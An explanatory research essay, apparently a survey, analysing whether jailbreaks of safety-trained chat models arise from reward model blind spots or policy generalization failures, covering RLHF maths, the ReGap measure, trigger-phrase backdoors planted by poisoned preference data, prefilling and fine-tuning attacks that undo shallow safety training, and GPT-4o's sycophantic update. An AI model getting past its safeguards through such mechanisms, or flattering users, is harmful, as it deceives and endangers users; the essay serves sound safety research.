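# Reward model blind spots and policy generalization failures as causes of jailbreaks

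## How a reward model shapes a chat model, and two ways a jailbreak gets through

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to give a harmful answer it would refuse to give if a user asked plainly. Developers typically train chat assistants to refuse such requests by fine-tuning them on human preferences and on feedback from other AI models (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, *Jailbroken*, 2023). In the classic version of this training, a second model, the reward model, scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model so that its answers score higher. Researchers call the chat model in this setup the policy.

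A successful jailbreak has two obvious explanations. Either the reward model would have given the harmful answer a high score, in which case training would not have discouraged it, or the reward model would have given it a low score and the policy produced it anyway. These faults need different fixes, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the training works.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

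Developers start with a model that has learned to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Such a model does little besides continue text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a sentence about the US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Lambert describes three steps for turning such a model into a chat assistant. Developers first teach the model to follow user requests, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the model against that reward model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

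InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, is a well-documented case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to label data for it, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

1. The contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The model that comes out of this step serves as the reference model, the fixed point to which the policy later stays close.
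2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these pairs.
3. The policy answered prompts from a third set of about 31,000, which carried no human labels at all. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifted the policy towards higher scores.

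The reward model and the policy thus learn from different prompt sets. At OpenAI, the reward model's set included prompts written by contractors, while the policy's set held only prompts from customers. A reward model may therefore have been trained on a kind of request that the policy was not trained on, or vice versa.

A language model can also produce the comparisons from a written rubric, which is cheaper than collecting them from people. RLHF is now only one part of what Lambert calls post-training, along with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A current assistant's refusals may therefore come partly from stages that don't use a preference reward model.

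### The arithmetic of reward

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired choices. If two answers to the same prompt have rewards r1 and r2, then

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r1 − r2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of two points gives about 88%. Training the reward model means choosing its parameters so that this formula assigns high probability to the choices the labelers actually made. In practice the algorithm minimises the average of −log σ(r_w − r_l), with r_w the reward of the answer the labeler preferred and r_l the reward of the other one.

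The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding ten points to every answer to one prompt changes no prediction. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions that differ only by a fixed amount for each prompt imply the same preferences and the same ideal policy. A score of 3.0 on a harmful answer therefore means little until someone scores a safe answer to the same prompt. The relevant quantity is the reward margin, the reward of the safe answer minus the reward of the harmful one.

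The reward model is also only a fairly rough estimate of what labelers prefer. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some groups of labelers and tested them on others, the models predicted the training groups' preferences 72.4% of the time and the held-out group's 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so many of the misses were presumably close calls.

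With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over training prompts x and over the answers y that the policy π gives to them. The second is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the reference model π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy tends to drift towards text that scores well for bad reasons. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of what can go wrong with the method, reports that language models trained without the penalty often end up writing nonsense. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward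 model is accurate.

This objective has an exact ideal solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. In words, take the probability the reference model gave to an answer and multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. For two answers to the same prompt Z(x) cancels, which leaves

π(safe) / π(harmful) = π_ref(safe) / π_ref(harmful) × exp(margin / β)

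A positive margin raises the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one, and a negative margin lowers them. Even ideal training on a correct ranking does not guarantee a refusal, because the result also depends on the reference model's original odds. With a margin of 2 and β at 0.5, training multiplies those odds by about 55. If the reference model made the harmful answer a hundred times as likely as the safe one, the harmful answer is still more likely after training.

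Real training also falls short of the ideal. The formula assumes the algorithm can set the answer probabilities for each prompt separately, but an actual policy uses the same parameters for all prompts. The expected reward is also averaged over only the training prompts, so the objective has no term for a prompt unlike any of them. The policy's response to such a prompt depends on how far the behaviour it learned on the training prompts carries over.

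Some models are trained without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the ideal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy, which let them train the policy directly on the comparisons. In this method, called DPO, the implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. Investigators who want an independent score for a jailbreak answer then have to use an outside reward model, whose scores may differ from any signal in the policy's training.

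### One disguised request, two sets of scores

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. In a harmless analogy, a cinema chain trains its assistant never to reveal how a film ends, and the ending stands in for a harmful answer. The assistant politely refuses a customer who asks for the ending (P). But when another customer asks for a bedtime story in which an old projectionist remembers the final scene (P′), the assistant writes the story and includes the ending.

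Suppose the chain's engineers run the reward model outside training to score two answers to the bedtime prompt, which is called direct scoring. The refusal gets 1.0 (all numbers here are invented).

If the spoiler story scores 2.5, the margin is −1.5, and by the Bradley-Terry formula the reward model predicts about an 82% chance that a labeler would prefer the spoiler. The comparison data may have included many charming stories but none that hid a spoiler. A reward model blind spot is a class of harmful answers that the reward model scores at or above a safe answer to the same prompt, and this story belongs to one. The definition is based on *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which counts a reward function as misspecified at a prompt when the worse answer gets the higher reward. The definition here also includes ties, because a tie gives training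 no reason to favour the refusal.

If instead the spoiler story scores −1.5, the margin is 2.5 and the predicted preference for the refusal is about 92%. This is a policy generalization failure, because the reward model ranks the two answers correctly but the policy still wrote the story.

There are four combinations in all, depending on what the policy does and how the reward model ranks a harmful answer against a refusal.

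| | Harmful answer ranked below a refusal (margin above zero) | Harmful answer ranked at or above a refusal (margin zero or below) |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy answers safely** | Both parts work on this prompt | Blind spot that has not reached the output |
| **Policy answers harmfully** | Policy generalization failure | Blind spot together with a harmful output |

In the top row, the policy has not produced a harmful answer, so someone has to write one for the reward model to score. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures in much the same way and matches each type to a repair.

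A negative margin in the bottom right cell shows that the reward model has a blind spot, but it does not establish that the blind spot caused the answer. If policy training never included anything like the bedtime prompt, the reward model never scored such a story during training and so did not directly encourage one. The policy might have failed on that prompt even with a perfect reward model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which discusses the same two faults in AI systems generally under the names goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization, notes that both can be present at once.

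### Strict and loose senses of generalization failure

The bottom left cell needs a further distinction, because people use "failure to generalize" for two rather different claims.

In the loose sense, a policy generalization failure is any harmful answer that the reward model would have penalised. Anyone with access to the reward model can check for this by scoring the answer.

The strict sense also requires that training included similar prompts and rewarded refusals on them, yet the behaviour did not carry over to the new prompt. The failure would be strict if the cinema's engineers had trained the policy on hundreds of requests for endings wrapped in fiction, and it refused all of those but then answered the projectionist prompt. If they had used only plain questions, it would be a failure only in the loose sense. To tell which kind of failure occurred, an investigator needs to know the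 training coverage, which a reward score doesn't show. Training coverage is how far the training prompts included the kind of prompt on which the policy later fails.

Published explanations of jailbreaks include generalization failures in both the loose and the strict sense. Wei and colleagues describe the loose sense, using the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where a model's general abilities extend to some unusual kind of input but its safety training does not. Their leading example is text in an encoding that the model learned from its original training data. They think safety training probably contained no such inputs, so the model was never trained to refuse them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the same idea but proposes that techniques a model resists individually can succeed in combination. This is closer to the strict sense,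 because safety training did cover the individual techniques. How similar two prompts must be for the strict sense to apply is a matter of judgement, and no source settles it.

Research on simpler systems shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward if its training covers too narrow a range of situations. In one well-known case, an agent in a video game was rewarded for collecting a coin and for nothing else. It learned to go to the end of the level instead, which led it to the coin during training but not afterwards. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that a wider range of training situations prevented the error in this game. They also warn that developers will struggle to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment.

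### What the diagnosis decides

Fixing a blind spot requires new preference data. Labelers, or a model in their place, have to compare answers of the kind that the reward model scored wrongly, and developers have to retrain the reward model on those comparisons before training the policy again. On the affected prompts, more policy training against the old reward model would make the harmful answer more likely, because the margin is negative.

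The remedy for a policy generalization failure is to train the policy again on a broader set of prompts, leaving the reward model unchanged. This can take much less human effort, because prompts for the reinforcement learning step need no labels, but it works only if the reward model also ranks answers correctly on the new prompts. Shah and colleagues therefore advise developers to ensure they have a good scoring function before they try to prevent misgeneralization. But Casper and colleagues list jailbreaks among the weaknesses that a policy can have even after training on a perfect reward signal.

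One harmful answer from InstructGPT shows how hard it can be to tell afterwards which failure was responsible. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model offered practical tips. This wasn't a jailbreak, because the request was plain, but the same two explanations are possible. Shah and colleagues first suggest that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model mostly on innocuous questions, where an informative answer was always right, and that the model extended this behaviour to a question where it was wrong. They also point out that OpenAI had told its labelers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, which Ouyang and colleagues confirm. Labelers following that instruction might well have preferred the tips, and a reward model that accurately reflected their preferences would have scored the tips above a refusal. One of InstructGPT's developers told Shah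 and colleagues that the rewards on such questions were probably quite noisy, with some labelers preferring the harmful answer and others not. The tips and a refusal may therefore have received similar scores, and Shah and colleagues did not decide between the two explanations.

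## The view that the reward signal is at fault

The idea of a reward model blind spot is based on a definition by Xie and colleagues, who draw from it the much stronger conclusion that reward misspecification is the primary cause of safety-trained models' vulnerability to attack. On this view, a jailbreak works because the reward function ranks a harmful answer to the disguised prompt above a harmless one.

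This view is worth taking seriously because reinforcement learning trains the policy only to get high scores, whatever else its developers may have wanted, so errors in the scores become errors in the policy. The reward model is also a neural network trained on a limited set of prompts, so we should expect it to misjudge answers to strange prompts for much the same reason we expect a policy to go wrong on them. Xie and colleagues name two sources of error: noise in the human preference data, and prompts that the training data did not cover.

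The claim is hard to check because outsiders usually can't see the reward function behind a chat model, and training often has several phases. Xie and colleagues therefore infer a reward from the policy's behaviour.

### Inferring a reward from the policy

The derivation starts from the formula for the ideal policy in the previous section. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

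The last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The factor β is a positive constant, so it changes the scale of the reward but not its sign. Xie and colleagues drop both and call what remains, log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], the implicit reward. An answer has a high implicit reward if fine-tuning made it more likely than it was under the reference model.

They then define ReGap, short for reward gap, as the implicit reward of a harmless answer minus that of a harmful one:

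ReGap = log[π(safe) / π_ref(safe)] − log[π(harmful) / π_ref(harmful)]

Rearranging the terms makes this easier to interpret:

ReGap = log[π(safe) / π(harmful)] − log[π_ref(safe) / π_ref(harmful)]

ReGap is therefore how much fine-tuning changed the log odds of the safe answer over the harmful one. A positive value means fine-tuning moved the odds towards the safe answer. If training reached its ideal solution, ReGap equals the reward margin divided by β, and a negative value means the reward function ranked the harmful answer higher. Xie and colleagues treat a ReGap near or below zero as a sign of misspecification.

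DPO uses the same log ratio, but it trains the policy so that the ratio fits preference data. Xie and colleagues apply the ratio to any fine-tuned model, including one that only learned to imitate example answers. Such a model was trained without a reward model, and its "reward" only describes how its behaviour changed.

### What ReGap detects

Xie and colleagues first tried the measure on five models that other researchers had sabotaged on purpose. Each started as Llama2-7b and went through standard RLHF on poisoned preference data. The poisoning planted a backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Xie and colleagues then counted how often ReGap was negative across a set of test prompts:

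| Text added to the prompt | Share of prompts with a negative ReGap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 20% |
| Triggers belonging to the other four models (average) | about 40% |
| The model's own trigger | nearly 99% |

Saboteurs caused the harmful behaviour in these models by changing the preference data, so the models are good evidence that a corrupted reward signal is enough to produce something very like a jailbreak.

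The 99% figure is less impressive as a test of ReGap because of how Xie and colleagues chose the answers. They used the policy's output with the trigger as the harmful answer and its output without the trigger as the safe one. The policy was therefore likely to give the harmful answer on the triggered prompt. Any model that reliably switches answers when a trigger is present would probably get a negative ReGap on this test, whether it learned to switch from a bad reward model or from examples of switching. The 20% figure raises a different problem, because ReGap labelled about a fifth of the plain prompts misspecified even though the policy's own answers to them counted as safe.

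In their other test, Xie and colleagues took real attack prompts that two automated systems had produced against the chat model Vicuna-13b, and measured how well ReGap separated the successful attempts from the failures. They compared it with target loss, the usual measure in earlier attack research, which measures only how unlikely the policy is to give one particular harmful answer. ReGap had an AUROC of 0.97 and target loss 0.82. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random success ahead of a random failure, so guessing would score 0.5. Prompts with a negative ReGap almost always led to a jailbreak, while many prompts with a low target loss did not.

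An AUROC of 0.97 is strong predictive performance, but two details of the set-up limit what it implies about causes. First, an attack counted as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrases such as "Sorry". Second, ReGap includes the probability of the policy's usual harmless answer, which is normally a refusal when the request is harmful, and target loss does not. Part of ReGap's advantage may therefore come from measuring refusal directly.

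The other problem is that Xie and colleagues used Llama2-7b as the reference model for all their target models. Vicuna-13b has nearly twice as many parameters, so it can't be a fine-tuned version of Llama2-7b, and the log ratio between the two isn't the implicit reward from the derivation. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the reference should ideally be the target model before alignment, and report that a looser match also works in practice. That makes ReGap easier to use for detecting jailbreaks, but it also suggests that ReGap can predict them without recovering any reward that was present in training.

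### Why a negative gap does not identify the cause

The main weakness of the argument is that ReGap does not measure a reward model. It is calculated from four probabilities, all of which come from the policy and the reference model. Inferring a reward from those probabilities assumes that the policy learned its reward perfectly on every prompt, but a policy generalization failure is a case where it did not.

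The cinema assistant from the previous section shows the problem. Suppose the reference model was 4 times as likely to write the spoiler story as to refuse, and the trained policy is 20 times as likely. ReGap is log(1/20) − log(1/4), or about −1.6. At least two histories could lead to this number:

- The reward model has a blind spot for spoilers inside stories. Its margin on the bedtime prompt is −0.8, β is 0.5, and the policy learned this faithfully. The predicted ReGap is −0.8 / 0.5 = −1.6.
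- The reward model is right, with a margin of +2.5. But training included no disguised requests for endings, only plain ones, along with many harmless requests for stories that earned high scores. The policy became more likely to write any story a customer asked for, including this one, and ReGap came out at −1.6.

In the second history, Xie and colleagues' measure would indicate misspecification even though the reward model ranked the two answers correctly. Telling the histories apart requires running the actual reward model on both answers, or repairing only the reward model and checking whether the jailbreak stops. ARES includes repairs of this kind.

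Xie and colleagues could reply that they never mention a separate reward model in their definition. If every fine-tuned model has an implicit reward, then by that definition a model that fine-tuning has made more likely to give a harmful answer has a bad implicit reward. This is consistent, but it makes the claim almost a restatement of the jailbreak, and developers can no longer use it to identify which part to fix. The reply works better for models trained with DPO. DPO training adjusts the implicit reward itself, and the same parameters serve as both reward and policy, so it is hard to say what separate reward would have been correct.

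Llama2-7b-chat presents the opposite difficulty. The tests used the correct reference model, Llama2-7b, so the log ratio has the meaning given in the derivation. ReGap stayed positive on every test prompt, including those with attack text added. By this measure there was no misspecification to exploit, yet the attack succeeded on 5 of the 104 test prompts (4.8%) in a single attempt and on 11 (10.6%) within ten attempts.

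Xie and colleagues interpret the positive gaps as a sign that this model is robust, which is fair, since the same attack succeeded on 94.2% of prompts within ten attempts against Vicuna-13b. The few successes still need an explanation, and there are at least three candidates:

- Fine-tuning may have moved the odds in the right direction but not far enough. If the attack text makes the reference model 1,000 times as likely to comply as to refuse, and the policy is only 10 times as likely, ReGap is log(100), or about +4.6. The policy will still usually comply.
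- ReGap compares one particular harmful answer with one particular safe answer. The policy may have given some other harmful answer that the measure never examined.
- The keyword test may have counted some harmless answers as successes because they contained no stock refusal phrase.

The first candidate matters most for the larger question because it describes a harmful answer that could arise even if the reward model ranked both answers correctly and the policy learned those rewards perfectly. The paper's results don't settle which candidate is right, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that misspecification, as ReGap measures it, accounts for every jailbreak. Calling misspecification the "primary cause" allows for exceptions, but supporting that claim would require counting them, which can't be done with a measure built from the policy.

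### How often explicit reward models get safety wrong

Researchers have released many explicit reward models, which are separate from any policy. Benchmarks test whether these models score a known better answer above a known worse one. If the models often scored harmful answers above harmless ones, that would be evidence, independent of ReGap, that the reward signal is at fault.

Good reward models rarely prefer a harmful answer to a proper refusal when the request is plainly worded. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 450 safety prompts. Each prompt came with one answer that properly declined and three that complied, and a reward model got credit only if it scored the proper answer highest. The leading models scored between about 88% and 97%, compared with 25% for guessing. A model fails a prompt if any one of the three bad answers scores highest,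 so its error rate on any single pair of answers is probably lower still.

Overall scores were similar on earlier benchmarks, which used pairs, so guessing gives 50%. Leading models in *RM-Bench* (2024) scored roughly 86% to 96% on safety. But a reward model can average near 90% and still be wrong more than a third of the time on one type of request. *RewardBench* (2024) divides safety into five sub-categories, and two of its models scored between 82% and 99% on four of them but only about 62%, not far above chance, on the fifth, a set of questions that a chat model should decline to answer.

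Xie and colleagues support their case with a different figure, reward accuracy below 80% when two answers to an instruction differ only subtly. That is a real weakness, and *RM-Bench* reported even lower accuracy, about 45% to 56%, on its hardest items. But those items cover chat, mathematics and code as well as safety, and a refusal usually differs from a harmful answer in ways that aren't subtle.

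The preference data makes a measurable difference. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models from several starting models on two collections of comparisons, called Tulu and Skywork. For each combination they report the model with the best overall score, and its safety accuracy was as follows:

| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 81.1% | 88.0% | 89.8% |
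| Llama 8B Instruct | 86.7% | 92.0% | 89.6% |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 78.4% | 83.6% | 79.8% |

Training on Skywork data instead of Tulu data cut the error rate by roughly a quarter to two fifths for every starting model, although the Skywork collection is less than a third of the size. This fits the argument that a reward model's blind spots come from the comparisons it was trained on. The starting model also matters, since with the same combined data, the Qwen-based reward model made about twice as many safety errors as the Llama-based one.

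None of this shows how reward models handle disguised requests. The example Malik and colleagues print is a plain request for instructions to build a homemade tattoo gun. They obtained some of the harmful answers by jailbreaking other models, so the benchmark partly tests whether a reward model recognises the output of a jailbreak, but not whether disguising the request would change the score.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) come somewhat closer in *Reward Auditor*, which tests 26 reward models on items altered in ten ways. Five of the changes affected the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five affected the answers, such as synonyms, extra length or translation into another language. For each item, they used the Bradley-Terry formula to compute the reward model's confidence in the better answer before and after the change. They then divided the average drop in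 confidence by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size, and tested whether chance could explain the result.

Translating the answers in ordinary chat reduced the confidence of 22 of the 26 reward models by a statistically significant amount, and synonyms were nearly as damaging. The models were robust on mathematics and code but fragile on safety, both where the right answer was to help and where it was to refuse. The safety prompts from *RewardBench 2* exposed more weaknesses than those from *RM-Bench*. A high score on unmodified items does not guarantee stability. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.7% on safety in *RM-Bench*, but it had significant confidence losses on chat under eight of the ten changes.

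These effect sizes are not error rates. If a reward model's confidence in a refusal falls from 95% to 80%, it still ranks the refusal first, so this is not a blind spot, but the drop can still affect training. A confidence of 95% corresponds to a margin of about 2.9, and 80% to a margin of about 1.4. With β at 0.5, ideal training multiplies the odds of the refusal by 361 in the first case and by only 16 in the second. A reward model could contribute to jailbreaks without misranking any pair, by giving a weak signal on unusual wording. The two-way split counts such a case as a policy failure because the margin is positive, even though the reward model seems partly responsible.

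Some evidence suggests that this fragility carries over to policies. Zang and colleagues chose five robust and five fragile reward models and used each to train two policies, one in a clean setting and one with reworded prompts and answers. GPT-5 then compared the two policies in each pair. The more fragile the reward model, the worse the policy trained on reworded text tended to do against the clean one, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The change in the reward model's plain accuracy was a poor predictor of this result (−0.261, not statistically significant). But the experiment involved only ten reward models and measured the quality of general conversation, not safety.

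Malik and colleagues likewise found that a reward model's benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to its effect in training. They trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models, starting from an average score of 54.1 across nine tasks. A reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised the policy's average to 60.2. Another scored 72.9 but came from a different model lineage, and it raised the average only to 54.5. It is therefore risky to infer a policy's behaviour from its reward model's benchmark score, whether that score is high or low.

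Reward model errors may contribute to jailbreaks even when they are rare, although an error rate of 3% to 12% seems far too small to explain an attack that succeeds on more than 90% of harmful requests. The benchmarks measure average performance on prompts that were not chosen for their difficulty, while an attacker tries many wordings and keeps the ones that work. Training and answer selection also search for high scores, which favours answers that the reward model overrates. But for the reward view to explain most jailbreaks, reward models would have to do much worse on disguised prompts than on plain ones, and these benchmarks don't establish that they do.

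### A case where the developer blamed the reward

In one well-known case that did not involve jailbreaks, a developer with full access to its own training blamed the reward. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

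OpenAI wrote in its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that the weights of these signals shape the result. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

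The reward explanation is more convincing here than for most jailbreaks. The bad behaviour appeared in ordinary conversations, without any disguise or attack, so there is less need to suppose that good behaviour failed to carry over to unfamiliar prompts. The proposed mechanism is also specific. If users vote for agreeable answers and training includes those votes, the policy can be expected to become more agreeable.

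But OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company thought each change might have contributed. It fixed the problem by restoring the previous version, which undid all the changes at once. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have directly tested whether that signal was at fault.

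The account also describes a reward fault that is easy to miss. OpenAI said that its primary signal had lost influence, but did not claim that the signal was wrong. Suppose that signal scores an honest answer 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 1.5 higher (both numbers are invented). With weights of 80% and 20%, the combined margin is +0.5 and training favours honesty. With equal weights, the margin is −0.25 and training favours flattery, although neither signal has changed. The same could happen with separate signals for helpfulness and safety. An investigator who compared a jailbreak answer with a safe one using the safety signal alone might find that the safe answer scored higher and blame the policy, when the combined reward had favoured the harmful answer.

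## The view that the policy fails to generalize from a correct signal

On this view, the reward model would have scored the harmful answer below a refusal, and the failure comes from what the policy learned from such scores. Wei and colleagues set out most of this explanation in 2023. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls their account a "prominent hypothesis" and adds that researchers do not understand well why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

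### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues proposed mismatched generalization as one of two ways in which safety training fails. They say it happens because pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does, so a model acquires many abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* adds that safety training on limited data tends to overfit to the patterns in that data.

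Competing objectives arise when a model cannot both refuse a prompt and do something else it was trained to do. Models learn to follow harmless instructions and to continue text in a likely way. If a prompt contains a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the answer, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation once the model has followed that instruction.

Jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives are hard to attribute to either the reward signal or the policy's generalization. The KL penalty can leave the policy giving an answer to which the reference model assigns high probability, even though the reward model scores a refusal higher. Wei and colleagues mostly mean this kind of conflict. They point out that InstructGPT's objective included both the KL penalty and a term for predicting ordinary text, which makes a trade-off between safety and pretraining unavoidable. But if helpfulness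 and safety compete inside a combined reward, the fault may be in the signal.

The researchers tested their ideas by trying 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, which the companies had presumably trained their models to refuse, and labelled the answers by hand. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of the requests and Claude to none. For each model, at least one method succeeded on every request. On another 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, at least one of the three strongest methods succeeded on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

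Those totals show that the models were vulnerable but not why. Some narrower comparisons are more informative:

- **Instructions about form.** One method that dictated the form of the answer worked on 22% of requests with GPT-4. A version with a neutral instruction in its place worked on 6%. Another such method fell from 25% to zero when the researchers reversed its rules. This is what competing objectives would predict.
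- **Encoded text.** GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of requests in an encoding that it could read. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, and 91% of its answers were unclear, because it mostly could not follow the encoding. The vulnerability arrived with the ability.
- **Role play.** There is some evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. A role-play prompt that worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 worked on none with Claude, which even refused a harmless control request in the same format. Other kinds of attack still got through.

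These results suggest that models are safe on the kinds of prompts their training covered and unsafe elsewhere. Reward model blind spots would produce much the same pattern, since unfamiliar prompts can mislead a reward model too. Wei and colleagues warn that a weaker model cannot flag encoded text it cannot decode, and that human labelers may also struggle with it. They did not score any answers with a reward model, and they acknowledge that closed models limited them to "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses.

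### Safety training that fades after the opening words

Better evidence for a fault in the policy comes from models whose internal probabilities researchers can inspect. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment.

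Simple arithmetic shows why it might happen. The probability of a harmful answer h to a prompt x is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

π(h | x) = π(first token | x) × π(rest | x, first token)

Training can make a complete harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability that the model starts one. The model then looks safe in ordinary use. But if something gets it past the opening, it is as likely to continue as it was before safety training.

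Qi and colleagues tested this by comparing the chat and pretrained base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 judging the answers. About 96% of the Llama chat model's answers opened with one of two stock refusal phrases. The researchers then gave the base models, which had no safety training, the opening words of a refusal and let them continue. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Since a base model already continues a refusal once it has started, safety training only needs to teach the model to begin one.

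They also measured the KL divergence between chat and base models at each token of a set of harmful answers. The models differed far more over the first few tokens than later. Finally, they started the Llama chat model's answer with the opening tokens of a harmful one and recorded how often it continued the harmful answer. The right-hand column shows the result after a repair described below.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Original chat model | After recovery training |
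|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

For the repair, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions so that the model would keep its other behaviour. The fine-tuning also made the model more resistant to attacks that do not supply the opening of the answer. The success rate of one such attack, which adds an optimised string to the prompt, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. The repair only slightly reduced the model's general usefulness. Because it changed only the policy, it is good evidence that a defect in the policy contributed to these jailbreaks. The attacks that still succeeded suggest that shallowness is not the whole explanation.

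Reinforcement learning can leave this defect in place because, as Qi and colleagues point out, the reward model scores only answers that the policy itself produces. If the policy has learned to open with a refusal 999 times in 1,000, only one answer in 1,000 starts harmfully. The reward model may give that answer a very low score, but the policy gets almost no practice at stopping partway. Imitation training doesn't help either, because people rarely write examples in which someone begins a harmful answer and then stops.

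The reward model, by contrast, normally gives one score after reading the prompt and the complete answer. When the cinema assistant from the earlier example writes the first line of its bedtime story, there is no spoiler yet, but the finished story that the reward model scores contains one. A policy can therefore be shallow even though its reward model ranks finished answers correctly.

The formula for the ideal policy makes this more precise. It also holds for any two answers that share the same opening:

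π(stop | opening) / π(go on | opening) = π_ref(stop | opening) / π_ref(go on | opening) × exp(margin / β)

The margin here is the difference in reward between an answer that breaks off after the opening and one that goes on to the harmful content. If the reward model scores the first higher, ideal training raises the odds of stopping at every point in the answer. If training barely changes those odds after the first few tokens, the policy has fallen short of that ideal.

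Even ideal training might not be enough, because the result still depends on the reference model's original odds of continuing rather than reversing course. Those odds probably favour continuing by a wide margin, since ordinary text seldom reverses itself mid-paragraph. Wei and colleagues describe this conflict with pretraining.

The argument about reward models is also based on how they work rather than on a test of one. If nearly every refusal in the comparison data opens with the same few phrases, a reward model could learn to rely on the opening too. Researchers could check this by having a reward model score answers that open with a refusal and then comply, and answers that start to comply and then stop, but Qi and colleagues did not do so.

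Later work suggests that depth depends partly on how developers train the policy. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a staged training schedule on 200 unsafe answers. Averaged across three models, the staged schedule suppressed the unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO over the first 128 tokens. The gain extended past the opening, with average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rising from 3.3 to 9.0.

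Shallow training also helps explain why fine-tuning can undo safety so easily. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. The full attack raised the rate to 88.9%, but only to 4.6% when they added a penalty that mainly limited changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens.

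Shallowness explains why a model that has started a harmful answer does not stop, but not why it failed to refuse in the first place, for instance when the request was in an unusual encoding. Explaining that under the policy view still requires something like mismatched generalization.

### Signs of recognition inside the policy

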